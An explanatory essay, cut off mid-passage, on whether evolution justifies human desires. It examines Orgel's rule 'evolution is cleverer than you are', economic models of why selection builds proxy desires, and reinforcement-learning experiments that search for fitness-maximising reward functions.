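# Evolution as a guide to human desires, and the argument that evolution is smarter than you

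## What selection favours, and what "evolution is cleverer than you are" claims

People sometimes defend or attack a human desire by appealing to evolution. The argument is roughly that natural selection has shaped humans and their ancestors for a very long time, while no living person has thought about the matter for more than a few decades, so the desires that selection produced deserve some deference even when nobody can say what they are good for. Its usual slogan, "evolution is cleverer than you are", began as a joke among biologists. Whether the argument works depends on what natural selection does, which desires it shaped, and what the person using the slogan thinks it proves.

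### Natural selection

Natural selection happens when individuals in a population differ, their offspring inherit some of those differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive to breed. Traits that lead to more surviving offspring then become more common. Nobody has to choose anything, and the animals don't have to know it is happening.

Small differences are enough. Suppose that one person in a hundred carries some variant, and that carriers leave 1,001 surviving offspring for every 1,000 that the same number of other people leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation. If inheritance is simple copying, the variant reaches half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.001 generations, or about 4,600. At 25 years to a generation that is some 115,000 years, for an advantage that no observer would ever notice. The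 biologist Richard Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, reports a fuller calculation by J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of selection: an advantage of one in a thousand can carry a rare mutation through a whole population in a few thousand generations. (Most new mutations, helpful ones included, vanish by bad luck while they are still rare. The sums describe the lucky ones.)

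Arguments about desires often use two measures of success. Reproductive success is the number of surviving descendants an individual leaves, counted over a stated number of generations. The number of generations matters because a woman whose eight children all die childless has high reproductive success after one generation and none after two. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for a full sister and one eighth for a first cousin. These figures measure shared variation within a population rather than total genetic overlap, so the 95% of genes that people share with chimpanzees is not the relevant number, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

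The weighting gives a rule for when selection favours helping a relative, known as Hamilton's rule, which *Your Evolved Intuitions* uses to explain why people feel more responsible for close kin than for strangers. Selection favours the help when

c < r × b

where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r their relatedness. Giving up one child to help a sister pays, in this currency, only if she raises more than two extra children. For a cousin the figure is more than eight. An uncle with no children can therefore do quite well, which is a reason to be careful before calling a childless life an evolutionary failure.

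An adaptation is a heritable trait that spread because of an effect it had on fitness in past environments. It need not be useful today. Hedgehogs roll into a ball when threatened, and Dawkins points out that this does little to protect them from cars. Rolling up is still an adaptation because it protected their ancestors from predators. A trait's ancestral environment is the set of selection pressures under which it evolved, not one place or date. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) say the human ancestral environment included hunting, gathering fruit and nuts, courtship, parasites and hand-to-hand fighting, but not speeding cars or tax returns. They take it to span at least 200,000 years, though some traits, such as a liking for sweet things, are probably much older than the human species.

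Selection also has no foresight. Because copying happens one generation at a time, a variant that helps its bearers reproduce now will spread even if it ruins their descendants later. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers, describes an example. Programmers let the mutation rate itself evolve, on the accepted view that this would improve the results, but the populations evolved to stop mutating altogether. The likely reason is that most mutations do damage, so the lineages that copied themselves exactly had fitter offspring in the next generation, and the improvements they gave up were too far in the future to affect selection. The effect disappeared when the set-up no longer forced selection to favour short-term gains.

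Selection has no overall plan either. Foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape foxes. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* compares this to a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away, which nobody would design.

Writers still say that evolution "tried" to make people do things, which is harmless if one remembers that the word is shorthand for natural selection. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight explains in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that people either leave more copies of their genes in the next generation or they don't, and that genes with more copies get more chances to copy themselves again. People don't need to be aware of any of this. In dynomight's example, a friend called Alice who buys a grapefruit or starts a weekly board game night will explain it by hunger or fun, and is unlikely to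 mention her genes. Sweetness, fun and status are proxies, meaning things people want for their own sake that used to lead to more descendants.

### Orgel's second rule

Leslie Orgel (1927–2007) was a British chemist who first became known for his work on the theory of metal compounds and then, from 1964, studied how life began at the Salk Institute in California. *Leslie E. Orgel*, a memoir by a friend and a former student (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013), traces "Orgel's rules" to experiments on evolution in the test tube. In one of these, which Orgel and Sol Spiegelman published with colleagues in 1970, an enzyme copied RNA from a virus that infects bacteria in the presence of ethidium bromide, a chemical that inserts itself into the RNA and interferes with copying. The starting RNA could not replicate at a concentration of 60 micromolar. The evolved RNA replicated readily at 100 micromolar, and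 it had also come to need ethidium to replicate at its best. An observer might have guessed that the RNA would become resistant, but its dependence on the chemical is harder to predict.

Orgel's first rule, about enzymes, is that if a reaction runs too slowly or wastefully on its own, we should expect a protein to evolve that improves it. His second rule is "Evolution is cleverer than you are." According to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007), Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, "jokingly credited" his friend with the second rule, while conceding that common scientific assumptions often rest on a lack of evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought it to a wide readership in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. In a passage that the free-market blogger DBx (2026) reproduces, Dennett describes biologists who are baffled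 by apparently bad design and later find that they had underestimated it.

The rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are" is a reply to a particular bad argument. Someone claims that evolution could not have produced a thing because they cannot imagine how, or that a trait is useless because they cannot imagine a use. It is fair to reply that the failure may lie in their imagination, but this shows only that their bafflement is weak evidence. They still do not know what the trait does, or whether it does anything.

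Orgel and Crick did not assume that everything in an organism is there for the organism's good. Their 1980 paper, "Selfish DNA: the ultimate parasite", describes stretches of DNA that persist because they are good at getting copied, whether or not they help the body that carries them. Dunitz and Joyce add a corollary that is perhaps more useful than the rule. When an attempt to evolve a molecule in the laboratory goes wrong, researchers say "You get what you select for", meaning that the molecules met the experimenter's test but not the intended goal.

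Yudkowsky, in *The Wonder of Evolution*, instead finds the marvel in evolution's "being stupid and inefficient and working anyway". The two sayings conflict less than they seem to. A slow, blind process with a vast number of trials can leave products that no engineer would have thought of, and "cleverer" describes those products but is a poor description of the process. The distinction matters for desires because people defer to a clever adviser on the assumption that the adviser has considered their situation, and selection does not consider anything.

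The rule still has a modest use in biology. *The vaccinologist's "dirty little secret"* (2021) uses it to persuade designers of HIV vaccines to study the structures that nature already uses, alongside designing their own. *Questioning the preclinical paradigm* (2014) uses it to encourage drug researchers to study animals that have adapted to extreme conditions. In both cases the rule suggests where to look, and experiments can then show whether anything is there.

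The argument that evolution is cleverer than you are extends naturally from molecules to minds. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, set their field the goal of understanding "the design of the human mind", and if minds have a design, a critic can underestimate it. Bostrom and Sandberg pose a related question, the "evolutionary optimality challenge", to anyone who wants to improve human beings: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They think "nature knows best" has a grain of truth but also important exceptions. Larry Arnhart, in *Human Nature is Here to Stay* (The New Atlantis), goes further and argues that evolution has shaped human desires, along with bodies and brains, in ways that "resist technological manipulation".

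Later uses of the saying go beyond biology. DBx applies it to markets and to the economists who want to correct them. The Wolf Report's *Evolution is cleverer than you are* suggests that anyone wondering whether men or women are more valuable might examine how nature has already solved the problem. But selection changed how common different variants were, and value is not a quantity in that process, so selection did not solve that problem. The newsletter turns a joke about how easily biologists underestimate evolution into a method for ranking people, but offers no premise about value to connect the two.

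### Three claims in one slogan

People who defend a desire by saying "evolution is cleverer than you are" can mean at least three things, and they shift between them mid-argument.

The *design claim* is that an evolved trait probably improves fitness in a way its critic has missed. This is what Dennett means by "evolution is cleverer than you are", and it is the closest reading to Orgel's. It is a probabilistic claim about biology and history.

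The *tracking claim* is that acting on human desires leads to reproductive success. In *Evolution as a Parasite*, Miessler makes a strong version of the claim, writing that human goals and the goals of evolution "are identical". The economist Robin Hanson takes selection just as seriously but disagrees. In *On Evolved Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that selection favours roughly whatever yields more descendants in the long run, but that humans ended up with "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will value descendants directly, which implies that people mostly don't yet.

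The *normative claim* is that people ought to want what selection favoured. *Against Evolutionary Ethics* (2024) challenges the bluntest version, which makes reproduction the highest good. Hanson does not go that far. He allows that people may decline to play the evolutionary game, so long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. Someone could believe this forecast without changing what they want. Agnes Callard, his co-host on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, argues that evolution may explain where a motivation came from, but that a purpose is a different matter.

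The liking for sweet food shows how the claims differ. It probably evolved because food was often scarce and sweetness marked ripe fruit and honey, so people who sought those out fed themselves and their children better. The liking served a purpose, so the design claim holds. In a town where soft drinks are sold on every corner, someone who indulges the same liking gets bad teeth and perhaps diabetes, and has no more children as a result, so the tracking claim fails. This history doesn't support the normative claim either, because it gives no one a duty to want sugar.

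Suppose instead that a liking for sweetness did nothing for our ancestors' fitness and was a side effect of taste receptors that evolved for another purpose. Suppose also that people with a sweet tooth now have slightly larger families because they meet partners in cafés. The design claim would then be false and the tracking claim true, but it would still be odd to conclude that anybody ought to like cake.

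In the remaining combination, the design and tracking claims are false and the normative claim is true. This would arise if the sweet tooth had evolved as a side effect and now left people with fewer children, but some moral theory had established that people ought to want what selection favoured, namely more descendants. The normative claim would then imply that people ought not to have a sweet tooth, so it cannot defend a desire without support from the biology. It is also ambiguous, since "what selection favoured" could mean the proxy (sweetness) or the descendants that the proxy used to bring, a distinction that did not matter while the two went together.

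So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Even if someone proved that the sweet tooth is well engineered, a dieter could not conclude from this whether to have a second slice of cake.

### Three desires to check

The desire for sweet food is the easiest of three good test cases to reconcile with selection, and the desire for few children looks like the hardest. Wanting one child or none seems to oppose selection directly, and birth rates have fallen across much of the world. The desire may still be compatible with selection, which depends on how many descendants people and their relatives leave over several generations. It might be an old adaptation, a by-product of other desires, or something quite new.

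The desire for less anxiety is different because anxiety is itself plausibly an adaptation. A nervous ancestor may well have outlived a calm one. Tricycle's *Why Buddhism Is True* makes a similar point about craving, saying that natural selection favours recurring dissatisfaction because it keeps people looking for more food, sex and status. If anxiety is similar, much of it is normal, and a person who takes a pill for it is overriding an adaptation, not repairing a fault. Someone who suffers from anxiety and someone who defends it could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to take the pill.

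Judging an appeal to evolution in any of these cases takes three steps. The first is to test the design claim by asking which desires selection would build and whether it built this one. The second is to test the tracking claim by asking whether acting on the desire still leaves more descendants and, if it doesn't, whether a changed environment explains why. The third is to ask whether a person has reason to share selection's standard.

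## Working out which desires selection would build

People want food, sex and status for their own sake, and many want all three more than they want children. This is puzzling because selection spreads whatever leaves more descendants, so one might expect people to want descendants and to treat everything else as a means. They would eat, for example, only to live long enough to raise a family. If there is a good reason why people don't work this way, knowing it should help to sort the desires that deserve some deference from those that don't.

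### Adaptation-executers

The usual answer is that selection shaped the mechanisms that produce behaviour but does not adjust what a person does on a given occasion. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe individuals as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection acted on people's ancestors and left people with tastes, fears and attachments, which combine with a person's circumstances to produce behaviour.

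One example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. The better question to ask is what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the long age of glaciations in which humans evolved. There may be no such mechanism, since Susan may just be copying her mother. It is a mistake to ask instead how Susan is increasing her fitness by salting her eggs.

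Tooby and Cosmides expect evolved goals to be immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, because nobody can observe how a single decision affects their fitness. Selection works without anyone observing these effects, so it can link a cue to a response even when no individual could have learned the connection. Their examples include pregnancy sickness and the sexual aversion people tend to develop towards those they grew up with.

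Yudkowsky took up the phrase in 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He points out that a screwdriver made for cross-head screws won't reshape itself to fit a slotted one, because its purpose existed only in the designer's head. He then separates four facts about a taste bud. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to the brain's learning circuits. Its consequence today may be weight gain and fewer dates, and its meaning is whatever the eater makes of it. Only the shape is in the taste bud. The other three correspond fairly well to the three claims inside "evolution is cleverer than you are". The design claim is about causes, the tracking claim is about consequences, and the normative claim is about meaning.

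His other essay of that year, *Thou Art Godshatter*, adds that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant results. No such animal could work out that eating in autumn would help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but a brain that makes fat taste good gets the same result without the reasoning. When human ancestors did begin to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Rebuilding the whole system around one goal would have taken many coordinated changes at once, and selection works through small changes that each have to improve fitness on their own.

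The two accounts disagree about whether a pure descendant-seeker is possible. Tooby and Cosmides think a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" probably cannot be built into any computational system. Yudkowsky thinks it could be, in principle, if the creature were also born knowing everything its ancestors' successes and failures implied about food, mates and so on. The economists who have modelled the question are closer to Yudkowsky's view, and their work shows what the missing knowledge is.

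### Why wanting descendants would not be enough

Someone who wanted only descendants would have to work out how to get them, and could learn very little about that from their own life. People have a handful of children, far too few to show which diet or which mate was the better choice. The economist Arthur Robson made this argument in 2001, in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* and in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, where he calls the difficulty a "small sample problem". (A utility function describes what someone wants by assigning a number to each outcome.)

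Robson and Robalino (2025) give a small worked example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields one child a third of the time and two children two thirds of the time, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses those chances and averages 4/3. An experimenter tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more children, and tosses a coin if they tied. Experimenters choose A outright in 4/9 of cases and by coin toss in another 2/9, so a third commit to the worse option. People born liking A never make this mistake. Not counting children from the trials, experimenters average 14/9 children, about 7% fewer than people born liking A. At that rate, the ratio of people born liking A to experimenters doubles roughly every ten generations.

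Learning works much better when results come quickly. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits, choosing between two options with unknown chances of reward, came within 5% of the best possible score. A bird could not learn that fast if its only feedback were the number of its grandchicks. Robson compares a liking for food to the way the chess program Deep Blue scored positions. The program could calculate only a limited number of moves ahead, so it needed a value for each piece still on the board. An analysis of many finished games could supply those values, and other people's lives play the same role for human desires.

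Feedback also explains a pattern in what people fear. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why many people have a horror of snakes and almost nobody has a horror of mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal once in 1,000 trips and otherwise harmless, while eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal twice in 1,000 times and otherwise makes the eater sick. The mushroom is more dangerous, but people who eat it nearly always get a warning. Someone who crosses the swamp 100 times has about a 90% chance of noticing nothing wrong and so concluding that it is safe. An inborn fear is most useful where people would die before they could learn of the danger from experience. For the person who wants less anxiety, then, an absence of bad experiences is poor evidence against a fear of this kind.

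Poor feedback would matter less if people were born with an accurate picture of how the world works. Samuelson and Swinkels's main argument is that the difficulty of building in that knowledge is the most important limit on selection. Mutations can easily strengthen or weaken a sexual urge, but they are much less likely to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure varies with the partner's age and health. Even today's patchy knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and a taste for certain foods probably guides eating better. Samuelson and Swinkels show that if people understood causes and probabilities perfectly, selection would favor a desire only for descendants over any mixture of desires that included food and sex.

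In the model, a person faces one choice, such as whether to eat something risky. Eating and refusing each give some chance of surviving to reproduce, and the person estimates both chances from clues. Pleasure in eating can correct the person's error if they misread the clues at the point where they are undecided, but it adds nothing if they read them correctly there.

In one of their numerical examples, the chance of success from eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the person knows it exactly. The chance from refusing is always 1/3, but the person guesses it at random between 0 and 1. The guesses average 1/2, so the person turns down too much food. The best correction is a pleasure in eating worth a third as much as success itself. This raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%, compared with about 55.6% under perfect knowledge. The pleasure recovers a bit under half of the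 loss from ignorance, but it also makes the person eat some things they should have refused.

The strength of a desire is therefore a poor guide to how important its object is. People need no special desire for courtship if they like sex and can see that courtship leads to it. They do have an overwhelming urge to blink, because they are unlikely to have good information that it would be wise to go a minute without blinking. A strong urge can mean that the action was very valuable to our ancestors or that they tended to misjudge its value, and the urge feels the same either way. So Samuelson and Swinkels treat a gut feeling as one piece of information. They would weigh a pregnant woman's cravings or unease about a business deal, but would ignore the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter.

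Even temptation may have a use. A hunter probably has decent information about how dangerous today's hunt is, but poor information about whether there will be a famine next year. Selection would therefore favor letting the hunter's judgement decide whether to go hunting, while making it painful to walk away from a steak that is already cooked. To avoid temptation, a person with such desires may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve steak, or put the cashews back in the cupboard. A critic cannot infer bad design from this struggle with self-control, because on this account the inner conflict would have been useful in the ancestral environment too.

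### How strong should the desire be?

In a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) work out how much weight an inherited desire should have relative to a person's own judgement. They imagine a game between an individual and Nature, their shorthand for natural selection.

The game runs as follows.

1. Nature knows s, which stands for facts that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. Knowing s, Nature picks the individual's utility function, with the aim of maximising expected fitness.
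2. The individual doesn't know s, but does know t, which stands for local facts such as where the prey is and how strong it looks. The individual picks an action x that gives the most expected utility in the light of t.
3. The true state of the world, σ, decides how much fitness the action brings.

Rayo and Robson consider two easier ways to get good choices and reject both as unrealistic. First, if individuals were born knowing s, they could want offspring and nothing else. But nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, although mates with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good. Second, Nature could attach a reward to the right action for every possible t. This would produce an automaton with no need to think, but people plainly think about their circumstances and change their minds. That leaves a person who has a fixed desire, shaped by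 s, and reasons from t.

Their main theorem is that, under some smoothness and ordering conditions, fitness plus a term that depends only on the action and s leads the individual to the best choice for every s and t, which fitness alone almost never does.

The simplest case makes this concrete. Let fitness be y = −(x − σ)², so that the best action equals the true state and fitness falls with the square of the miss. Suppose that s and t are both readings of σ with independent, normally distributed errors, whose variances are v_s and v_t, and that nobody has any other information. Precision is one divided by variance. The best estimate of σ is then λs + (1 − λ)t, where

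λ = (1/v_s) / (1/v_s + 1/v_t)

is the precision of Nature's information as a share of the total. An individual who knows only t will arrive at that estimate if their utility is

y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

The second term is the inherited desire. It makes the individual dislike straying from s, and dislike it more the better Nature's information is.

Let x be the amount of fat to eat, with v_s = 1 and v_t = 4. Then λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the desire has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If s = 10 and t = 5, someone who cared only about offspring would eat 5 units. Someone with the inherited desire minimises (x − 5)² + 4(x − 10)² and eats 9 units, which equals 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.

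Judged on t alone, this person's move from 5 to 9 raises the expected squared miss from 4 to 20, so they are knowingly trading offspring for fat. But averaged over all the situations the model allows, the expected squared miss is 0.8 for people with the desire and 4 for people without it. The strongest defensible version of the design claim is therefore that a desire can conflict with its owner's best estimate of what leads to descendants and still be the reason that people like the owner leave more of them.

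Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of precision with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though the many river crossings pose the greater danger overall. The information available to selection about large animals with fangs was precise, since there is seldom a good reason to approach one. A river is often worth crossing, so it made sense to leave that decision to the traveller's judgement. The example is only an anecdote, and it also shows that a well-made fear can make a modern hiker worry more about the smaller risk.

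They also sketch an account of why people care what others have. If a neighbour with the same inherited desire chooses first, the choice partly reveals what the neighbour knows, so the second person does better by giving it some weight. With the variances above, the second person's best choice is five sixths of the neighbour's choice plus one sixth of their own reading. If the neighbour eats 9 and the second person's own reading is 7, the second person should eat about 8.7. A built-in dislike of differing from the neighbour produces this behaviour. The sketch explains the desire to match the neighbours better than it explains the desire to outrank them. The more natural explanation for wanting rank is the general one, that a person can see who defers to whom but can't see how many grandchildren the deference will bring.

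Few people fit the model, whose individual still wants offspring to some degree and knows how actions and circumstances determine fitness. The direct interest in offspring fades only as λ approaches 1. Rayo and Robson therefore explain why other desires would exist alongside a desire for fitness, but Yudkowsky's history better explains why the desire for fitness is mostly absent. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) objects more broadly that Robson's earlier scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary work, and argues that including those ideas gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

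### What happens when the environment shifts

Rayo and Robson concede that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, especially given contraception, but they don't calculate how much change it can withstand. The following extension is this report's own.

Suppose that the best action has moved by δ since the desire evolved. The inherited s still points at the old best action, while t is a reading of the new one and is as accurate as before. A person with the desire still chooses λs + (1 − λ)t, and their expected squared miss is now

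λ²(v_s + δ²) + (1 − λ)²v_t

A person who ignores the desire and goes by t has an expected squared miss of v_t. Substituting λ = v_t/(v_s + v_t) and simplifying, the desire still beats ignoring it exactly when

δ² < v_s + v_t

In the example, the variances sum to 5, so the desire is worth following for any shift smaller than about 2.24 units. The table gives the expected squared miss for several shifts. Its last two columns are for someone who knows roughly how far the world has moved but not which way, and who gives s the best weight given that.

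| Shift δ | Follow the desire | Ignore it | Discount it | Best weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4 | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 4 | 2.86 | 0.29 |

At a shift of 3, the person does worse by obeying the desire than by ignoring it, and does best by giving it a little over a quarter of the weight. So evidence that the environment has changed is rarely a reason to ignore a desire entirely. Someone who knows both the size and the direction of the change can instead add δ to s and recover the original 0.8.

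The sum v_s + v_t is also the average squared gap between s and t when nothing has shifted. A desire therefore stays worth following as long as the shift is smaller than the ordinary disagreement between inherited desire and personal judgement. The gap in the worked example, 10 against 5, is suspiciously large by that measure, because chance alone would produce one that big about one time in forty. A person whose desires conflict that strongly with their judgement has some reason to suspect that the world has changed, or that their judgement is worse than they think.

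Better knowledge can also make a desire obsolete, even when nothing outside the person has changed. If the desire keeps its old strength and δ is zero, the person does better without the desire once the variance of their own information falls from 4 to below 2/3, perhaps because somebody has invented nutritional science.

All this assumes independent errors, a quadratic penalty and no other information, and nobody has measured these variances for any real desire. The algebra is still useful because it shows that the design claim depends on how precise selection's information was compared with the critic's, and on how far the best action has moved since. The usual appeal to evolution relies instead on how long selection has been at work. A long time helps only if conditions held steady enough for the information to become precise, and it doesn't prevent a later shift. Tooby and Cosmides (1990)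 make the same point without the algebra in *The Past Explains the Present*: if behaviour is adaptive today, and not by luck, it is because selection built a mechanism under past conditions that present ones resemble.

### Searching for the best reward by computer

The economists prove that a desire for something other than fitness should help a creature with limited knowledge. Computer scientists have searched for such desires. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built simulated creatures that learn during their lives, tested thousands of different sets of desires in them, and measured which set led to the most fitness.

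The first world is a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These locations are fixed during a creature's life but change from one life to the next. The creature gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

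The creatures learn by a standard method called Q-learning. A creature keeps a table with a number for every action in every situation, which estimates how much reward will follow, with later reward counting slightly less. After each step it updates the number for what it just did:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + 0.99 × best value in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the creature learns. The creature usually takes the action with the highest number and occasionally tries one at random. The reward in this formula is the creature's desire, and it is separate from fitness, which the researchers count but the creature never sees.

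Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced more fitness than the best reward that tracked fitness directly, meaning one that took account of hunger alone. The overall winner had these values:

| State | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
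| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry creature with these desires gets 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, so it wants water for its own sake, even though water has no direct effect on fitness in its world. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward included some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Other reward functions made the creatures so fond of drinking that they were thirsty far less of the time but didn't eat enough, which lowered their fitness.

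The bottom row is a reason not to assume that every detail has a purpose. A thirsty creature cannot eat, so the 1.0 arises only when thirst returns just as the creature eats, and the winning creature then gets twice as much reward from the meal as it otherwise would. This may have a use, but the researchers leave the not-hungry states out of their analysis because they are rare, and the value of a detail that makes little difference to fitness may be close to arbitrary.

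The second world produced something like curiosity. It had two boxes, and a closed box contained food. When the creature opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped, and the open box later closed at random. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the creature could not gain any fitness during that time. The best reward function still made being hungry beside a half-open box less unpleasant than being hungry elsewhere. Creatures with this reward spent their youth opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they were ready to eat at nearly full speed. Creatures with the best fitness-based reward had to learn what the boxes were for after the food appeared.

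*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. It plans ahead on the false assumption that what it currently sees is all there is to know. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because it got stuck expecting food where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function mostly rewarded the bird for doing things it had not done lately, with a weight of 0.989 compared with 0.147 for eating, and birds with this reward ate about 409.

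These experiments show that the reward that produces the most fitness need not be a reward for fitness itself. This is partly true by definition, as the later paper acknowledges, because the search includes fitness-based rewards among the candidates, so the winner can never do worse than they do. The real findings are the size of the advantage and that it comes from the creatures' limitations. If the creatures lived long enough in a stable world and had a learning method that was sure to find the best behaviour, a simple reward for fitness would be enough. Samuelson and Swinkels reached the same conclusion about people with perfect knowledge.

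The simulations cannot show that human thirst or curiosity arose in this way. The researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, so the search could not have found a taste for anything else. They also set the rate at which boxes close so that running between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. And they searched a list exhaustively, which is much more thorough than natural selection. The later paper collects evidence from real animals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. The taste for exploring also persists when no food follows, whereas a taste acquired by association with food would fade. This is decent evidence that curiosity is built in, but it leaves open how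 well selection set its strength.

Later researchers have applied the method in harder settings. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes evolved rewards in robots, simulated physics tasks and Atari video games. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that each of the built-in rewards researchers have designed fails in its own way, but that some may make up for one another's weaknesses. That would be a reason for a creature to have several desires, even if no single one is very good. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that theories which derive rewards from the body's needs must still appeal to evolution to explain those needs, and calls for a formal account of the evolutionary process.

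Competition makes it hardest to work out which desires selection would build. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), the creatures evolve their rewards while playing the video game Pong against an opponent. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when creatures evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the best reward keeps changing and evolution has no clear fixed point to settle on. The value of a display of status depends on how hard everyone else is trying, while sugar is worth much the same to a hungry body whatever the neighbours want. Selection's information about status therefore probably goes out of date faster than its information about food.

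## Checking that the desire was selected for, and how well selection could do

Selection would have favored men who could tell when a woman was ovulating, since they would have wasted less effort courting at the wrong time of the month. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, call this a reasonable hypothesis but admit that there is little solid evidence that men have this ability. Even when there is a good argument that selection would produce a trait, someone still has to check whether it did, and how well it could have done so.

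### Evidence that a desire is an adaptation

An inherited trait may be an adaptation, a by-product of one, or noise. The belly button is a by-product, since it has no function and is just the scar left by the umbilical cord, which is an adaptation. Noise is harmless random variation, which Buss and colleagues compare to the small bumps in the glass of a light bulb. A trait's function can also change. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them fly, a change biologists call exaptation. Desires can also come from culture, since people pick up many of their wants from the people around them.

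The usual test of whether a trait was selected for comes from the biologist George Williams, who in 1966 proposed looking for complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. A trait that solves a problem in many coordinated ways is very unlikely to be a side effect or to have arisen by chance.

In *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation*, Schmitt and Pilcher (2004) list eight kinds of evidence that a psychological trait is an adaptation: evolutionary theory, psychology, medicine, physiology, genetics, comparison with other species, studies of hunter-gatherers, and comparison across cultures. One kind counts as minimal support, two or three as moderate, four or five as extensive, and six or more as exemplary. They grade the quality of the studies separately, so even many questionnaire studies of college students add little support.

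The trouble with counting kinds of evidence is that the belly button would do rather well. People in every culture have one, other mammals have a version, and anatomists know how it forms. (Schmitt and Pilcher also ask for signs of function, which is where it fails.) What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the trait is an adaptation than if it isn't:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if an adaptation / probability if not)

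Suppose that 90% of adaptations and 60% of by-products are universal. Finding that a desire is universal then multiplies the odds that it is an adaptation by only 1.5. Suppose also that some precise fit between a desire and its supposed function has a 30% chance of appearing if the desire is an adaptation and a 1% chance otherwise. Finding that fit multiplies the odds by 30, and it would take at least nine independent findings as weak as universality to match it.

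Universality is especially weak evidence when culture could produce the same pattern. *Problems in evolutionary psychology* gives the example of sex differences that appear in many societies. Nearly all societies are more or less patriarchal, but this could result from differences in strength and childbearing without any drastic difference between male and female minds.

People who call a desire a by-product need evidence too. They have to identify the adaptation it came with and, as *Consciousness at sea* points out, explain how development ties the two together. Sometimes neither side has enough evidence. For example, many animals, and perhaps people, prefer a mate whom others have already chosen. *The neural basis of human female mate copying* describes this preference as complex, specific and possibly reliable, but finds no confirmation yet that it is efficient or that it solved a problem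 for human ancestors. The preference may just be ordinary social learning applied to partners.

### Sweetness and jealousy

The liking for sweetness does well on nearly every test. The tongue has a dedicated receptor for it, made of two proteins that fit together. Newborns prefer sugar solutions to plain water before anyone has taught them about food.

The best evidence comes from animals that lack the taste. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues at the Monell Chemical Senses Center traced this to the cat's gene for one of the two proteins, *Tas1r2*, which is missing 247 letters of DNA and cannot produce a working receptor. Tigers and cheetahs have the same deletion, which probably dates from a common ancestor. Other researchers later found the gene broken in different places in sea lions, spotted hyenas and several other meat-eaters, so it must have failed more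 than once.

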